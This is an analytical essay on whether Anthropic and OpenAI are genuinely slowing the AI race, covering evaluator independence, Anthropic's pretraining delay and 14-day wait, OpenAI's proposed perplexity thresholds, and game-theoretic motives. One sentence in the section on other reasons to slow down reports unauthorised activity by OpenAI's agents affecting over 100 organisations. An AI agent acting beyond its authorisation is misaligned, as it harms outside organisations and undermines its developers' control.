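The evaluators' independence is also uncertain. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture to work as an evaluator, and the two were already business partners. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had warned against such ties in an open letter. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that they broke its rules on sensitive information.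 Whichever account is correct, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

Even an excellent evaluator such as METR can report whether Anthropic's safety measures are weak, but cannot report that a company has broken a joint limit on the speed of AI development until the companies agree on one.

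### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and more time to improve the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

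This announced delay is stronger evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pauses. If a developer that would cooperate had a 30 percent chance of announcing such a delay, and one that always races had a 10 percent chance, the announcement would raise the probability that the developer would cooperate from 50 to 75 percent.

But a leader that only races can also be cautious if its lead is large enough, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With a lead of three months, Anthropic could delay six weeks for safety and still be ahead, while with a lead of one month it would fall behind. If a leader that only races would announce such a delay 20 percent of the time, the probability of cooperation rises only to 60 percent. UA.News adds that smaller experiments continued, which would make up for part of the lost time. A better test will be whether Anthropic's rivals use the delay to pull ahead or delay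 something themselves.

Anthropic also promised that after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. If AI needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, as he supposes, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

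The wait matters more when generations follow each other faster. Two more weeks would lengthen a six-month generation by about 8 percent, but if AI shortens each generation to one month, they would lengthen it by 47 percent. The wait would therefore slow a runaway race the most, though Anthropic could still use the previous model in the meantime. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the waiting period could grow.

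Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Acting alone, Anthropic accepts a wait of only 14 days. The difference could mean that Anthropic thinks 60 days is prudent but can't wait more than 14 while its rivals race, or that it wants credit for caution without giving up much.

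Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose limits on how far AI should surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of thresholds. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI points out that the proposal names nobody to verify compliance and sets no penalty for a breach.

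OpenAI has begun to publish its own perplexity figures, but outsiders cannot check them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Reliable figures could help rivals keep to an agreed limit, but if there were no such limit, they could cause the "curse of too much information" that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

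Anthropic now trains its most sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its systems. These measures guard against theft, but under mutual assured AI malfunction, a rival state could see them as protection against sabotage. The deterrence view would gain support if such a state protested or tried to act before the work was finished.

### Other reasons to slow down

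A developer may hold back for reasons that have little to do with its rivals' restraint, such as legal liability. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of those organisations might sue. Liability is a plausible motive for OpenAI's pauses, but it explains the calls for new laws less well. Amodei argues that a company that complies with AI regulation should still be liable for harm it carelessly causes. A company that wanted rules mainly to protect itself from lawsuits would ask for compliance to exempt it from that liability.

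Expected regulation is harder to rule out. In August developers faced the prospect of government vetting, and by early October the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. A company that expects strict rules may slow down early to influence them. But Amodei asks for federal rules that states could make stricter, and in 2025 he opposed an attempt to stop states from regulating AI.

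Amodei openly relies on reputation in his "race to the top", which depends on careful companies attracting better employees and customers, so that others copy them. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, suppose that restraint earns a company a reputation worth 1.5 whatever its rival does. R rises to 4.5 and S to 1.5, and the game becomes chicken, in which one company holds back while the other races. Reputation can therefore produce a single careful company without any cooperation. Restraint becomes the best move for both only if the reputation is worth more than 2, and it may be worth less once every company has it.

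Finally, established companies may want a slower race because they are winning it. Karpf stresses that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his first appeal, and his second came 11 days after the shares began trading. Limits on speed could keep the leader ahead, and compulsory audits would burden small newcomers more. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though the company denies that it ever sought to ban them.

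Self-interest of this kind would explain the appeals for common rules better than it explains the six-week delay, which gives OpenAI and Anthropic's other competitors time to catch up. The delay would look more self-interested if Anthropic turned out to have a long lead, or if Anthropic could not have started training in November anyway, for example because it was waiting for chips.
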